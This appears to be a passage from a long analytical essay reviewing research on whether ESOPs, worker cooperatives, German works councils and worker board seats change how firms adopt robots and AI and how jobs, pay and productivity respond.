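
After plants began to advertise for robot skills, job postings rose by about 80 more at ESOP plants than at conventional ones. For AI skills, the difference was 87. Adrianto and Ben-Ner conclude that demand for labor rises more at ESOP companies.

The difference may partly reflect plant size. If a plant that posted 90 jobs and a plant that posted 30 both double their postings, the first adds 90 and the second adds 30, although both grew at the same rate. The later slides match plants by their first-year postings, but this may not fully remove the effect of size. When Adrianto and colleagues adjusted the postings for plant size in the 2024 version, the result reversed, and conventional firms increased their hiring more.

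Job postings are also a poor guide to the number of jobs. *Robots and Work* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers US manufacturers that adopted robots, regardless of ownership. Postings rose by about 150 percent relative to plants without robots, but employment rose by only 15 percent. Many of the postings may have been for replacements, including technicians hired in place of workers whose skills the plant no longer needed.

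An appendix to the ESOP slides compares employment at ESOP plants that adopted the technology with employment at ESOP plants that didn't, so it can't show whether ESOP companies protected jobs better than conventional ones. For robots, the estimate is a loss of 25 jobs per plant, with a standard error of 71, based on 36 plants that had employed an average of 641 people. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 160 jobs to a gain of about 110.

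The estimate for AI, based on 40 plants, is a gain of 237 jobs. The gain is statistically significant when measured in jobs but not in percentage terms, so a few large plants may explain it.

Belloc and colleagues argued that workers with a say in decisions would direct automation towards unhealthy and dangerous tasks. The injury figures don't support this, though they come from the same 36 plants. After ESOP plants adopted robots, their injuries rose by 2.3 per million hours worked compared with ESOP plants without robots, from an average of 6.8. The slides' summary describes an equal reduction in injuries under both kinds of ownership, but the comparison with conventional adopters is too imprecise to show such a reduction.

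An ESOP company that adopts robots could keep all its own workers and still cause layoffs at a rival. *Robots and Work* finds that plants without robots lost employment, and attributes the loss to competition from plants that had them.

### Do employee owners "embrace" automation?

*Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology* states in its abstract that "employee owners embrace automation because of the gains from financial returns." Its evidence is that, among ESOP companies, an extra $100,000 in plan assets per participant is associated with about 15 percent higher odds of having robots and 37 percent higher odds of having AI.

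But plan assets are a poor measure of ownership. Many large ESOPs are combined with a 401(k), the standard US retirement savings account, so their assets include investments other than the employer's stock. NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* shows that in 2023, ESOPs at publicly traded companies held $1.69 trillion, of which only $159 billion was the employer's own stock. A company with many well-paid engineers would have large retirement accounts and use a lot of AI even if the engineers owned none of its shares.

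Adrianto and Ben-Ner tried a second measure for publicly traded companies, plan assets as a proportion of the company's equity. It has a weak link with robots and none with AI. The link with robots is no longer statistically significant in the main comparison once they add the further controls. Oddly, the measure's average is negative for companies without a collectively bargained plan, presumably because some of them have debts greater than the book value of their assets.

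The evidence on unions has also changed between versions. In 2024, Adrianto and colleagues found that unionized conventional firms were less likely to adopt robots, while companies with a collectively bargained ESOP were more likely to adopt them. That would fit Grout's account of hold-up, since workers who own shares have less reason to demand the returns from an investment. But in the later slides, the link between bargained ESOPs and robots is small and statistically insignificant, and the further controls reduce it almost to zero. Bargained ESOPs are still linked to AI adoption, but at a weaker level of significance.

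Employees seldom decide whether their company adopts robots. The law guarantees them a vote on only a few events, and NCEO notes that most ESOP companies never face any of these except a sale of substantially all their assets. Employees may still have informal influence. Blasi and Kruse report that 38 percent of ESOP employees have employee involvement teams at work, compared with 27 percent of employees who own no company stock. Those teams might help choose a machine or decide where to put it, but their existence doesn't show that employees embrace automation.

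*Don't Rage Against the Machines, Own Them*, published by American Compass, quotes Michael Quarrey, a vice president of the manufacturer Web Industries. Quarrey says he knows employee owners who love robots because they "will work all night and they don't take any profit-sharing." He is a manager describing other people's views, but the reasoning makes sense. A new colleague would take a share of the profit, so existing owners have a financial reason to prefer a robot as long as their own jobs are safe.

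A better test would be to ask ESOP participants about specific machines, or to compare companies where they vote on investment with companies where they don't. Firms governed by their members offer something closer to that test.

### What ESOPs do to productivity

Even if an ESOP has no effect on which machines a company buys, employees with a stake might put more effort into making new equipment work, or share ideas they would otherwise keep to themselves.

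*Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It links three confidential census datasets to pension filings, covering 6,200 manufacturing plants in 1,000 ESOP companies and 37,800 plants in 21,500 other companies. Earlier studies relied mostly on publicly traded companies, where employees own little, or on small samples. Plants that adopted an ESOP between 2010 and 2015 increased their labor productivity by an additional 5.6 to 6.7 percent. NCEO's *Research on Federal Datasets Finds Employee Ownership Companies More Productive* explains that this is the total over five years, based on about 600 adopting plants. Plants that also paid group performance bonuses gained about 13 percent.

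The researchers controlled for management practices, capital, materials, number of employees and union status. According to Optio's *Employee Ownership Lifts Productivity 5.6 to 6.7%, New Census Study Finds* (2026), a summary by a company that sells share-plan software, they also compared each plant with itself over time. This accounts for any lasting advantage that ESOP companies had from the start, but it can't rule out that companies adopt ESOPs when their prospects are improving. The researchers write in their research brief that ESOP adoption "increases" productivity, but they describe an association in the abstract of *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*.

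The estimate has fallen since July 2025, when Blasi, one of the researchers, told a Senate committee that initial results showed a 20 percent increase (*Testimony of Dr. Joseph R. Blasi*). The 2026 figure is about a third of that, which is still a substantial gain if ownership caused it.

The study doesn't measure robots or AI, and because it controls for capital, it isn't designed to detect gains that come only from having more equipment. It also doesn't show what happened to jobs. It measures productivity as the value of goods shipped and added to inventory, divided by hours worked. A plant with 100 workers and $20 million of output could raise its measured productivity by 6 percent by producing $21.2 million with the same people, or by producing the same $20 million with about 94. It could also charge higher prices, which is plausible if ESOPs are more common among firms that dominate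 their markets.

### Layoffs at ESOP companies

In several surveys, companies with employee ownership had fewer layoffs. In the 2014 General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, 1.3 percent of employees with company stock reported a layoff in the past year, compared with 9.5 percent of those without, according to the Employee Ownership Foundation's *Jobs Remain Stable in Employee Stock Ownership Sector of Economy* (2015). Blasi and Kruse's comparison of 0 percent with 6 percent combines three rounds of the same survey.

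These questions probably make ESOP companies look safer than they are, because they classify people by their current employer. Someone laid off by an ESOP company in March and hired by a conventional firm in June would count as a conventional employee who had been laid off. Since most employers have no ESOP, most people who lose an ESOP job and find new work will end up in the conventional group.

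Surveys of companies avoid this problem. The Employee Ownership Foundation's *Employee Owned Firms in the COVID 19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that majority-ESOP companies lost jobs at about a quarter the rate of other firms. It also states that they were 3.63 times more likely to retain non-managers, which can be true only if the other firms kept fewer than 28 percent of theirs. The foundation promotes ESOPs, but its finding on job losses is consistent with research on earlier downturns. A study co-authored by Kruse found half as many layoffs at companies with employee stock ownership during the two recessions before 2017, according to the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations' *Employee Ownership Companies Laid Off Half as Many Workers as Other Firms* (2017).

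Keeping workers through a slump is weak evidence about automation, as with the cooperatives' record in recessions, because the company may expect to need them again. But ESOP companies seem better prepared to move people into new jobs, since 70 percent of their employees reported receiving training in the past year, compared with 47 percent elsewhere.

### What workers own, and when they can collect it

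Blasi and Kruse put average ESOP assets at $164,000 per worker in private companies. Based on the figures in Blasi's testimony, company stock made up about half of these plans' total assets. In publicly traded companies that combine an ESOP with a 401(k), the average was $134,000, but only $18,000 of it was employer stock and property. Employees aged 55 or over, or with at least ten years at the company, averaged about $315,000. A few large accounts can raise these averages. Blasi and Kruse find no evidence that ESOP employees accept lower wages in exchange.

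The size of employees' stake determines how much of an automation gain reaches them. If an appraiser values the company at five times its yearly profit, the 100-worker firm that saves $1 million a year by replacing 40 people rises in value by $5 million. Ignoring tax and debt, each account gains $50,000 if an ESOP owns the whole company and divides the shares equally, but $1,000 if it owns 2 percent.

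The plan's rules determine whether the 40 receive their part. NCEO's *When Will I Be Paid?* explains that employees earn the right to their accounts over time. A plan may give them nothing until they have worked for three years and then everything, or 20 percent after two years and another 20 percent each year until they have it all after six. The newest workers could therefore leave with little or nothing.

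Workers who have earned their shares may have to wait to be paid for them. If an employee retires at the plan's normal age, payments must begin during the next plan year. If the company dismisses someone younger, it can usually wait until the sixth year after the year of departure, then spread the payments over five more years. A 40-year-old who loses a job to a robot in 2026 might receive nothing until 2032 and the last installment only in 2037. The wait can be longer if the company is still repaying the loan used to buy the shares.

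In the meantime, the plan may keep the account in company stock or convert it to cash. A former employee whose account stays in stock still shares in any value the robot adds to the company, and in any losses, while converting the account to cash leaves the gain to the people who still work there. An employee who takes the money before age 59½ generally pays a 10 percent penalty on top of income tax, with an exception for people who lose their jobs after 55.

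People who keep their jobs can't easily spend their gains either. Very few plans pay out any of the account while someone still works for the company. Participants with ten years in the plan can start moving money out of company stock at 55, but only up to a quarter of their shares at first and half at 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Employee Stock Ownership Plans (ESOPs)* (2025) warns that until then, they could lose their job and part of their retirement savings together if the company gets into trouble. The company could get into trouble because a rival automated first, or because it spent heavily on machines that didn't work.

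## How cooperatives share pay and protect jobs

The members of a worker cooperative elect its board, a power that employees in an ESOP rarely have. Studies of cooperatives can therefore show what workers do with control, provided the firms being compared are alike. Italian cooperatives produce about 30 percent less value per worker than conventional firms in the same province and industry, but Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, found no such deficit when following firms before and after their workers took them over.

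### When Italian workers buy their firm

In a worker buyout, employees of a struggling firm form a cooperative and buy its assets. They put in severance pay, unemployment benefits and sometimes savings, and a state-backed agency can match their money and add a subsidized loan. At Cartiera Pirinoli, a paper mill, the owners let the firm go bankrupt and laid off its 154 employees. A group of businesspeople who had seemed ready to take over the mill then withdrew, and the bankruptcy trustee suggested that the workers form a cooperative.

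Benveniste matched 93 buyouts with 326 conventionally owned firms that restructured in the same year without changing to worker ownership. Three years earlier, the two groups had similar average wages, size and hiring rates. Matching them this way addresses the most obvious selection problem, that buyouts usually begin with a firm in trouble. It can't fully separate the effect of worker control from that of the subsidized loans, although Benveniste estimates that most comparison firms used another state credit scheme.

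Base wages fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison firms. But members can receive part of the profit as a year-end dividend, which does not appear in the social security records. Benveniste estimated these dividends for the 34 buyouts with financial accounts, assuming that a profitable cooperative pays out 70 percent of its profit, the legal maximum. On that assumption, total pay rose by 2.4 percent, too little to distinguish from no change.

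That figure is an upper limit from firms where base wages had fallen by only 5 percent. The assumed dividends therefore added between 7 and 8 points. Benveniste calculates from other records that a profitable buyout pays a dividend about 72 percent of the time. If every payment were the maximum, dividends would add a little over 5 points, just enough to replace the lost wages. Members took a pay cut if many payments were smaller. The estimate also ignores the money members put in to buy the firm.

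Base pay fell most for the best-paid workers. It fell by 12.7 percent at the 90th percentile of a firm's wages, 5.4 percent at the median, and a statistically insignificant 3.5 percent at the 10th percentile. Workers who stayed through the buyout had similar cuts, so pay gaps narrowed not only because highly paid workers left. In the 34 firms with accounts, however, the cuts at the top and the middle don't differ significantly. Bought-out firms also became 15 percentage points more likely to have no managers.

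A year after the buyout, employment at the cooperatives was 36 percent lower than at the comparison firms, equivalent to 28 jobs in a firm of 78, the average size before the buyout. The cooperatives then hired heavily, and Benveniste finds no significant difference in employment from the second year on. The estimated long-run effect is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about 16 percent fewer jobs to 19 percent more.

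The records don't show who resigned and who was dismissed, because the cooperative is legally a new firm. Benveniste thinks most people resigned, since joining meant risking their own money. Representatives of a large cooperative association also said that non-managers are very rarely laid off in buyouts. But someone who leaves because they can't afford the risk has still lost a job, and the people hired later may not be the ones who left.

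Buyouts were also 13 percentage points more likely than the comparison firms to still be operating five years later. The employment estimates cover only firms that are still open, so they miss any jobs the cooperatives saved by avoiding closure.

Most of these results have held up as the sample has grown. An earlier version, Benveniste (2024), used 54 buyouts from 2011 to 2020. The current version's sample goes back to 1986.

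| Effect of the buyout | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Base weekly wage | −9.3% | About −9% |
| Total pay with estimated dividends | −5.3%, not significant | +2.4%, not significant |
| Ratio of 90th-percentile to median wage | −8.1% | −7.8% |
| Likelihood of having no managers | +33.8% | +30.5% |
| Employment soon after the buyout | About −35% | −36% |
| Value added per worker | Negative, not significant | +14%, not significant |
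| Revenue per worker | −28.4% | −12%, not significant |

The 2024 version also found that people who joined a buyout were 12.8 percentage points more likely to have a job somewhere within two years. That was the best evidence that buyouts protect the workers themselves as well as the number of jobs, but the 2026 version leaves it out. In the 2026 version, Benveniste also says only that voluntary resignations likely drove the early departures, which the 2024 version had stated as fact.

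### Productivity and equipment

Benveniste found no significant fall in productivity or investment, but 34 firms are too few to rule one out. The effect on value added per worker could plausibly be anything from a 6 percent fall to a 39 percent rise. Assets per worker, the closest measure to machinery, fell by an estimated 21 percent, with a range from a 47 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the cooperatives could have bought much less equipment than their rivals.

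*Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) used a larger Italian sample, with about 2,000 yearly observations of cooperatives and more than 150,000 of conventional firms from 1982 to 1994. After adjusting for industry, it found that a larger share of cooperatives than of conventional firms had very little capital per worker, but a larger share also had a great deal. The horizon problem and members' fear of risk would explain the cooperatives with little capital, but not those with a great deal.

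In France, Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago (2012) compared how much cooperatives and conventional firms produce from given amounts of labor and capital. According to The Nation, they found that conventional firms in several industries would produce more with their existing staff and equipment if they organized work as employee-owned firms do. This suggests that workers who govern their firm may use machines well once they have them. The comparison holds capital fixed, so it doesn't show whether those workers would buy the machines.

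The French result may also depend on who joins a cooperative. More than eight in ten of the French worker cooperatives founded between 1997 and 2001 started from scratch, so their founders had chosen to work that way. A conventional firm that copied their organization might not get the same effort from employees who had not chosen it.

### Pay moves more and jobs move less

Cooperatives differ most clearly from conventional firms in how they adjust pay and jobs in good and bad years. Pencavel and colleagues measured how far each firm's sales departed from their usual level, after allowing for industry and regional trends. When sales changed by 10 percent, pay changed by 1 percent in cooperatives and 0.3 to 0.5 percent in conventional firms. Employment changed by about 2.5 percent in cooperatives and almost 4 percent in conventional firms. For a firm of 1,000 people, a 10 percent drop in sales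 would mean about 27 fewer jobs in a cooperative and 38 in a conventional firm.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The employment figures hold pay constant. In a separate estimate that covers only cooperatives and does not hold pay constant, their employment changes by 5 percent. Pencavel and colleagues give no equivalent figure for conventional firms. Sales are also an imperfect measure of outside shocks, because a firm that loses staff for some other reason may sell less as a result.

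These cooperatives could adjust pay more easily because the law didn't then require them to follow the minimum rates in industry-wide union contracts, though a number did. Pencavel and colleagues estimate that cooperatives paid about 14 percent less than conventional firms, even with dividends included, based on workers who moved between the two. Cooperative workers' jobs were steadier even though employment protection rules didn't cover them and they had no right to severance pay if laid off. A 1998 law extended most of the bargaining and employment protection rules to cooperatives.

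*New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives* (Burdín and Dean, 2009) covers Uruguay during a period that included a much deeper recession. It uses social security records from April 1996 to December 2005 for every registered worker cooperative and for conventional firms in the same industries. The findings broadly match those from Italy and the US plywood mills, with employment less sensitive to changes in demand in cooperatives than in conventional firms.

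In *Workplace democracy and job flows*, Alves, Burdin and Dean (2016) used monthly records up to 2009 to count jobs gained and lost separately, because a firm that dismisses four people and hires four others shows no change in total employment. Conventional firms created jobs equal to roughly 4 percent of their workforce each month and cut nearly as many. Cooperatives did both at less than half those rates.

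Conventional firms as a group lost jobs every year from 1999 to 2002, while cooperatives as a group lost jobs only in 2002, and only slightly. Cooperatives' total losses were this small because people were starting new ones, some founded by groups of unemployed workers. Existing cooperatives also lost jobs during the recession, though fewer than conventional firms did.

Job stability also went almost entirely to members. Cooperatives created and cut hired workers' jobs at even higher rates than conventional firms did. Uruguayan law limited the share of workers affected by requiring a cooperative to have fewer than one permanent hired worker for every five members. Pencavel and colleagues describe similar priority for members in Italy, where non-members were more likely to lose their jobs after a bad shock, and a cooperative that had to let members go would encourage another cooperative to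 hire them.

Hired workers could sometimes become members. Alves and colleagues cite Dean's (2013) finding, in *¿Las Cooperativas de Trabajadores Degeneran?*, that about a fifth of members in Uruguayan cooperatives had started as employees. The ratio of hired workers to members seems to rise as cooperatives age. Ben-Ner's theory of degeneration predicts a link between this ratio and a firm's success, but studies in Uruguay haven't found one.

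Conventional firms could also save jobs by cutting pay, but they do it less. Alves and colleagues suggest this is because managers who ask for a pay cut may be exaggerating the firm's problems, and employees can't be sure of getting the money back when business improves. Cooperative members have better information about the firm and can vote to restore their pay. The drawback is that workers may stay in firms where they produce less than they could elsewhere. Even so, when Uruguay's economy boomed in the late 2000s, cooperatives also began to create and cut jobs faster.

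The pattern has exceptions. A survey of Uruguayan cooperatives by Alves, Burdín and colleagues found that both pay and employment varied less than in similar conventional firms. *Employment in cooperative societies*, which covered Spanish cooperatives of all kinds from 1995 to 2014, found no significant evidence that they protected jobs, and their employment became more sensitive to the economy after the financial crisis. *Employment and Wages over the Business Cycle in Worker-Owned Firms* (Garcia-Louzao, 2021) studied hired employees in Spain's worker-owned firms. These firms kept jobs better than conventional ones but still adjusted employment and hours as well as pay.

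### What happened to the plywood mills

The plywood cooperatives of the US Pacific Northwest are the clearest example of firms adjusting pay rather than jobs. Craig and Pencavel (1992) found that when the price of plywood rose, conventional mills employed more people for longer hours, but hourly pay hardly changed. In the cooperatives, hourly incomes rose, while employment and hours showed no significant change. Members therefore earned more in good years and less in bad ones.

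Craig and Pencavel studied prices and productivity but did not track what happened to members when a mill bought a labor-saving machine. The mills' equal hourly pay should have made mechanization easier to accept, because a member who moved to another job would keep the same rate, but it would not have helped if the mill had no other job to offer.

Some mills came to have many hired workers. At Olympia Veneer, they eventually far outnumbered the members who sold the firm, much as Ben-Ner's model would predict.

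Most of the mills that stayed cooperatives eventually closed. The large old trees that supplied their logs became scarce, and mills in the South began making plywood from pine in the 1960s. Later, oriented strand board, a cheaper panel pressed from strands of small trees, took over much of plywood's market. Conventional mills in the Northwest closed too, so worker ownership is unlikely to have been the main cause. Flexible pay had kept the cooperatives open through many swings in plywood prices, but it couldn't make up for a permanent loss of logs and customers.

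### When the work doesn't come back

Automation resembles the end of the plywood industry more than one of its bad years, because work that a machine has taken over won't come back. In a slump, members can share the loss by taking lower pay until orders return.

None of these studies isolates a change in technology. Pencavel and colleagues removed long-run trends from their measure of sales, so it would miss most of a steady decline across an industry. The Uruguayan and plywood studies look at prices and recessions, and Benveniste looks at a change of owner. A direct test would follow cooperatives and conventional firms that bought the same machine, and count the jobs of members and hired workers separately.

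The pay changes in these studies are also small compared with what automation could require. In the example of the 100-member cooperative whose rivals automate, members who refuse to automate earn $40,000 instead of $50,000 for as long as prices stay down. This 20 percent cut is about twice the fall in base wages just after the Italian buyouts. The cooperative's sales fall by about 14 percent, and by Pencavel and colleagues' estimate, a temporary drop of that size would lower pay by only about 1.4 percent.

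Members sometimes put up with falling pay for years. *Can worker cooperatives stabilize employment during a recession?*, which covers all Italian worker cooperatives from 2011 to 2018, reports that wages fell for most of that period. But people who accept falling pay in a recession have reason to hope the decline will end.

If a cooperative does automate, flexible pay could still give it time to retrain people. Suppose the same cooperative leases the $1 million system before prices fall, and the 40 members whose work it does spend a year learning new jobs. If they produce nothing that year, everyone earns $40,000 instead of $50,000. If each of them then adds $35,000 a year to the cooperative's income, everyone earns $54,000, and members recover the lost $10,000 in two and a half years. A conventional firm would have to persuade its owners to pay for the retraining year, or its employees to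 take a pay cut and trust that they would share in the gain.

Nobody has shown that cooperatives share pay and protect jobs when they automate. Their record in bad years makes it plausible that they would do so for members, but much less plausible for hired workers.

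## What works councils change when robots arrive

Research on works councils comes close to the direct test that is missing for cooperatives, because it has followed workers as machines arrived in their plants. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studies German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018, some with a works council and some without. A council normally can't stop an employer from buying a robot, but it has a say in each worker's pay grade and can resist dismissals and transfers. The paper describes this power to resist as a veto that only a labor court can overrule.

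### Who stayed at the plant

Findeisen and colleagues linked a survey of employers to the social security records of 17,721 production workers at 718 plants. They paired each worker at a plant that adopted robots with a worker at a plant that had never used them. The two worked in the same industry and broad type of job, at plants of similar size, and had similar pay and experience. Either both plants had a council or neither did.

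Findeisen and colleagues estimated the effect of robots by comparing the workers in each pair before and after the robots arrived. They did this separately for plants with and without councils, then subtracted one effect from the other. That removes any permanent advantage of council plants, such as lower staff turnover, but not every form of selection. Plants with councils are usually larger, more productive and better paying, and any of these could affect how a plant treats its workers when it automates. Allowing for plant size made little difference to the results.

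After three years, about 12 percent of the workers had left their original plant. At plants with councils, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed if their employer had bought robots. Plants without councils saw no such gain. Companies that adopt robots tend to grow, and councils seem to turn some of that growth into job security for existing workers.

The study found that total employment after robot adoption was about the same at plants with and without a works council. At plants without one, robots lowered workers' chance of having a job anywhere by only about 1 percentage point after three years, so most people who left found other work. *Technologisation*, a press release from ZEW, the research institute that published the study, makes the stronger claim that robots often come with job cuts and that works councils prevent these cuts.

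The automation was also modest. Plants that adopted robots in these years averaged 3.5 robots in 2018, while plants that already had robots in 2014 averaged 44. A council that can find new work for the people displaced by three or four robots might not be able to do so if the firm replaced 40 of its 100 workers.

### Older workers and routine jobs

Workers aged 55 to 60 gained the most. Without a council, robots lowered their chance of having any job by about 3 percentage points after three years. Councils raised it by about 2 points. Younger workers who left usually found another job, so for them a council mainly affected where they worked.

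Councils don't bargain over wages, and Findeisen and colleagues found no effect on the pay of production workers as a whole. But workers in simple, routine manual jobs earned about 3.5 percent more than they would have without a council. They typically earned about €95 a day, so the difference was a little over €3 a day. Their pay fell after robots arrived at plants without councils and stayed roughly constant at plants with them. Pay grades are a likely reason, since an employer who moves a machine operator to simpler work may also want to lower that person's grade. The estimate covers only workers who stayed at the plant.

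Some of this protection may have come at the expense of other workers. In a later summary of the research, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils also limited the earnings gains of employees outside production. That would narrow pay gaps within the plant without necessarily taking anything from its owners.

### Why the protection fades when workers are scarce

The effect of works councils on job security depended on how easily a plant could replace its workers. Findeisen and colleagues measured this by comparing vacancies with job seekers in each plant's region and occupations. Councils clearly increased retention in the quarter of plants where labor was most plentiful. In the other plants, robots had similar effects on retention with or without a council.

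In tight labor markets, plants without councils behaved much like plants with them, because a manager who expects to spend months looking for a qualified machinist has a good reason to retrain the one already on the payroll. The similarity doesn't mean that councils failed workers in those markets. The council's legal powers begin to matter when applicants are plentiful, because the manager's interests then diverge from the workers'.

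If many firms automated the same kind of work at once, the people who did it would become easier to replace, and councils would have more to do. But employers would also have more to gain from dismissals, and workers who lost their jobs would have fewer others to move to. A study of plants that each bought a few robots can't show whether councils would remain effective under those conditions.

### Better robots and more training

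A works council makes dismissals harder, so it should discourage so-so automation, as a no-dismissal rule does in a cooperative. The machines the firm still buys should raise productivity more.

Findeisen and colleagues found some signs that plants with works councils adopt higher-quality robots. Among 187 plants adopting robots for the first time, those with and without councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher at plants with councils. Fenced robots are usually large, versatile and productive, while cheaper ones are more often designed to work beside people. The researchers treat the fence as a sign of quality, though it could also mean that the robot does the whole job by itself.

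They also compared the two groups of plants before, during and after adoption, allowing for size, industry, age and the share of highly skilled staff. An asterisk marks statistically significant gaps.

| Plants with a council compared with plants without | Before robots | Around adoption | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher* |
| Share of workers trained in a year | 5 points higher | 15 points higher* | 7 points higher |
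| New hires in half a year | 3 fewer | 7 fewer* | 4 fewer |

The productivity result is less secure than it looks, because the gap before the robots arrived was estimated so imprecisely that it could already have been 30 percent, in which case the gap didn't change. The jump in training fits better with the other evidence, because it came when workers needed new skills and was as large for workers in simple jobs as for skilled workers. It would help explain how plants with councils kept more of their staff. But these are comparisons between different plants, and good management could produce both the training and the productivity.

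Findeisen and colleagues also conclude that councils don't hinder robot adoption. In their survey, 1.6 percent of plants adopted robots for the first time in this period, and the estimated rate was 0.4 percentage points lower at plants with councils. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so the data show no clear deterrent effect but don't rule out a large one.

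### Do workplaces with representatives automate more?

A much larger survey suggests that automation is more common where workers have representation. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) draws on interviews with managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces in 2019. About 7 percent of the workplaces used robots, and about a quarter had a union, works council or similar body. Those with such a body were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots than others in the same country and industry. Differences such as workplace size accounted for most of that gap, leaving 1.4 points.

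For digital tools that analyze data, the remaining gap was 3.8 points. Belloc and colleagues called these tools "software-based artificial intelligence" in their 2020 working paper and "advanced digital tools" in the published version. But the survey question covered only data analytics, which many managers may have understood to include ordinary software, so the result is a poor guide to how councils respond to AI that can do a clerk's job.

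By contrast, a 2019 study by Genz and others, cited by Belloc and colleagues, found that works councils reduced the use of digital technologies in German plants, except where many employees did physically demanding work.

A positive link counts against the hold-up argument, but employers might still buy robots to weaken a troublesome workforce. Robots should then be most common where workers have representatives and have recently gone on strike. Belloc and colleagues found no sign of this, but few workplaces had recent strikes, and the test's margin of error is nearly 7 percentage points either way, as large as the share of workplaces that use robots.

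Influence over training and working hours seems to matter more. Workplaces where managers said representatives had a moderate or great influence on training were 2.9 percentage points more likely to use robots than workplaces with no representatives. Where representatives had little influence, there was no significant difference. The link between representation and robots was also strongest in industries with more unpleasant and physically demanding work. Both patterns suggest that representatives make automation easier to accept when they can influence what happens to the people affected. But managers supplied all the answers, and those who get on well with representatives may be more likely both to describe them as influential and to try new machines.

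### The search for a causal effect

A well-run company might treat its union well and also buy robots, without one leading to the other. In the working paper, Belloc and colleagues tried to address this problem with an instrument, a factor that affects whether a workplace has representatives but has no other connection with robots. They used wage agreements that cover a whole industry, region or country. Such agreements give workers a reason to organize, and the unions that negotiate them can help workers do so.

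Workplaces under these agreements were 7.8 percentage points more likely to have representatives and 1.2 points more likely to use robots. If the agreements affect robot use only through representation, dividing the second number by the first gives an effect of representation of roughly 15 percentage points. That is about ten times the simple estimate, and it is statistically significant only at the weak 10 percent level.

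The condition in that calculation is hard to accept because wage agreements affect wages, and higher wages give firms a reason to buy robots. Belloc and colleagues call their findings exploratory and do not interpret them as causal, since their data contain no sharp change in workers' rights that would separate the effect of representation from the effects of other factors.

In Italian firms with more than 15 employees, workers have a legal right to require the employer to accept an elected representative body. In the published version of their study, Belloc and colleagues compared firms within five employees of this cutoff. Firms above it were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have representatives and 5.7 points more likely to invest in advanced digital tools over the next three years. They also trained more of their staff. There was no clear difference in robot purchases, but few firms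 of this size buy any.

The digital effect is suspiciously large. If it came entirely from the additional 9.3 percent of firms with representatives, representation would have to make those firms about 61 percentage points more likely to invest. Only 38 percent of all firms surveyed made such an investment. The same cutoff brings stricter protection against unfair dismissal and access to a state scheme that tops up wages when a firm cuts hours. Belloc and colleagues tried to account for these rules, but one of them may still explain part of the result. Managers might also behave differently just because their workers could now organize.

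Other economists have used the same Italian survey with a more unusual instrument, how much blood people in each province donated in 1995. They reasoned that workers organize more easily in altruistic places, and combined this measure with how common representation had been in the firm's industry and region. They concluded that representation makes a firm 15 percentage points more likely to adopt an advanced digital technology each year, or about 45 points over the three years covered. This estimate is hard to believe, because only 47 percent of firms adopted any such technology in that time, and the simple gap between firms with and without representatives was 12 points. Places with high blood donation also probably differ in many other ways that help firms invest.

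### Jobs with fewer tasks to automate

Representatives may also influence automation by shaping jobs long before anyone buys a machine. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2021) argues that employers who face no organized workforce tend to divide work into simple, repetitive tasks, which are easy to supervise but also easy to automate. Where workers have representatives, the employer can agree to more varied jobs in return for a commitment to work hard. People with interesting jobs also have more reason to organize, so varied work and representation reinforce each other.

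Belloc and colleagues used surveys from 2010 and 2015 to compare the automation risk of European employees with and without workplace representatives. They estimated how easily a machine could do each person's job from that person's description of their tasks. Workers with representatives were 3.5 percentage points less likely to have a job with an automation risk of 70 percent or more. The gap was about half the size of the one associated with using a computer at work, and it was larger for less educated workers. The researchers don't claim that representation caused the gap, because in their theory representation and automation risk influence each other.

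Another possible explanation is that workplaces with representatives had already automated their simplest jobs, leaving only the harder ones. This is less likely because the result held when Belloc and colleagues controlled for the number of robots in each industry and country, though they could do so for only part of the sample.

The measure is out of date. It treats a job as safer from automation if it involves complex tasks, solving unforeseen problems or applying one's own ideas. That was reasonable for the robots of 2015, but language models now do some of this work too. Such a job may now offer less protection, even if it is still a better job to have.

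### Seats on the board

The strongest causal evidence concerns workers' seats on company boards, which influence large investments more directly than a works council does. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared German corporations founded just before and just after the 1994 cutoff and concluded that the seats raised capital investment. Corporations with the seats had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, according to the summary of the paper's National Bureau of Economic Research version.

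As Jäger and Schoefer explain, the comparison also uses limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change in 1994, to check whether companies founded before and after the cutoff were diverging for some other reason. By 2020, Jäger and colleagues had softened the claim, saying that shared governance increases capital formation "if anything." Either version is evidence against hold-up, but the capital figure combines robots with buildings and other equipment.

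Board seats for workers had no detectable effect on labor's share of the firm's income. However, Scarpino's *Economic Democracy at Work* compared German companies in 2023 and 2024 and found that those with employee board members paid a larger share of their value added to workers. The findings could both be right, because Scarpino's data are newer and include companies where workers hold half the seats. But the larger share may also reflect other differences between the companies. Nobody has found a similar cutoff for German works councils, so the robot results could also reflect such differences.

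### Who is left out

The robot study covers production workers who had been at their plant for at least two years before the robots came. That excludes recent hires, many people on short contracts, and agency staff, who are on another company's payroll. An employer who has promised to keep the permanent staff can still end an agency contract. Belloc and colleagues cite research suggesting that unions sometimes accept the use of temporary workers to absorb changes in demand, because this protects the permanent ones. Members and hired workers in cooperatives have a similar relationship.

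People who might have been hired also lose out. Around the time of adoption, plants with councils hired about seven fewer workers in half a year than similar plants without councils, when the average was 14. They already hired somewhat fewer before the robots came, so adoption accounts for only part of the gap. Total employment was about the same, so the councils seem to have kept jobs for existing workers that would otherwise have gone to newcomers. That may be a good exchange if a 57-year-old would struggle to find another job and a 25-year-old wouldn't.

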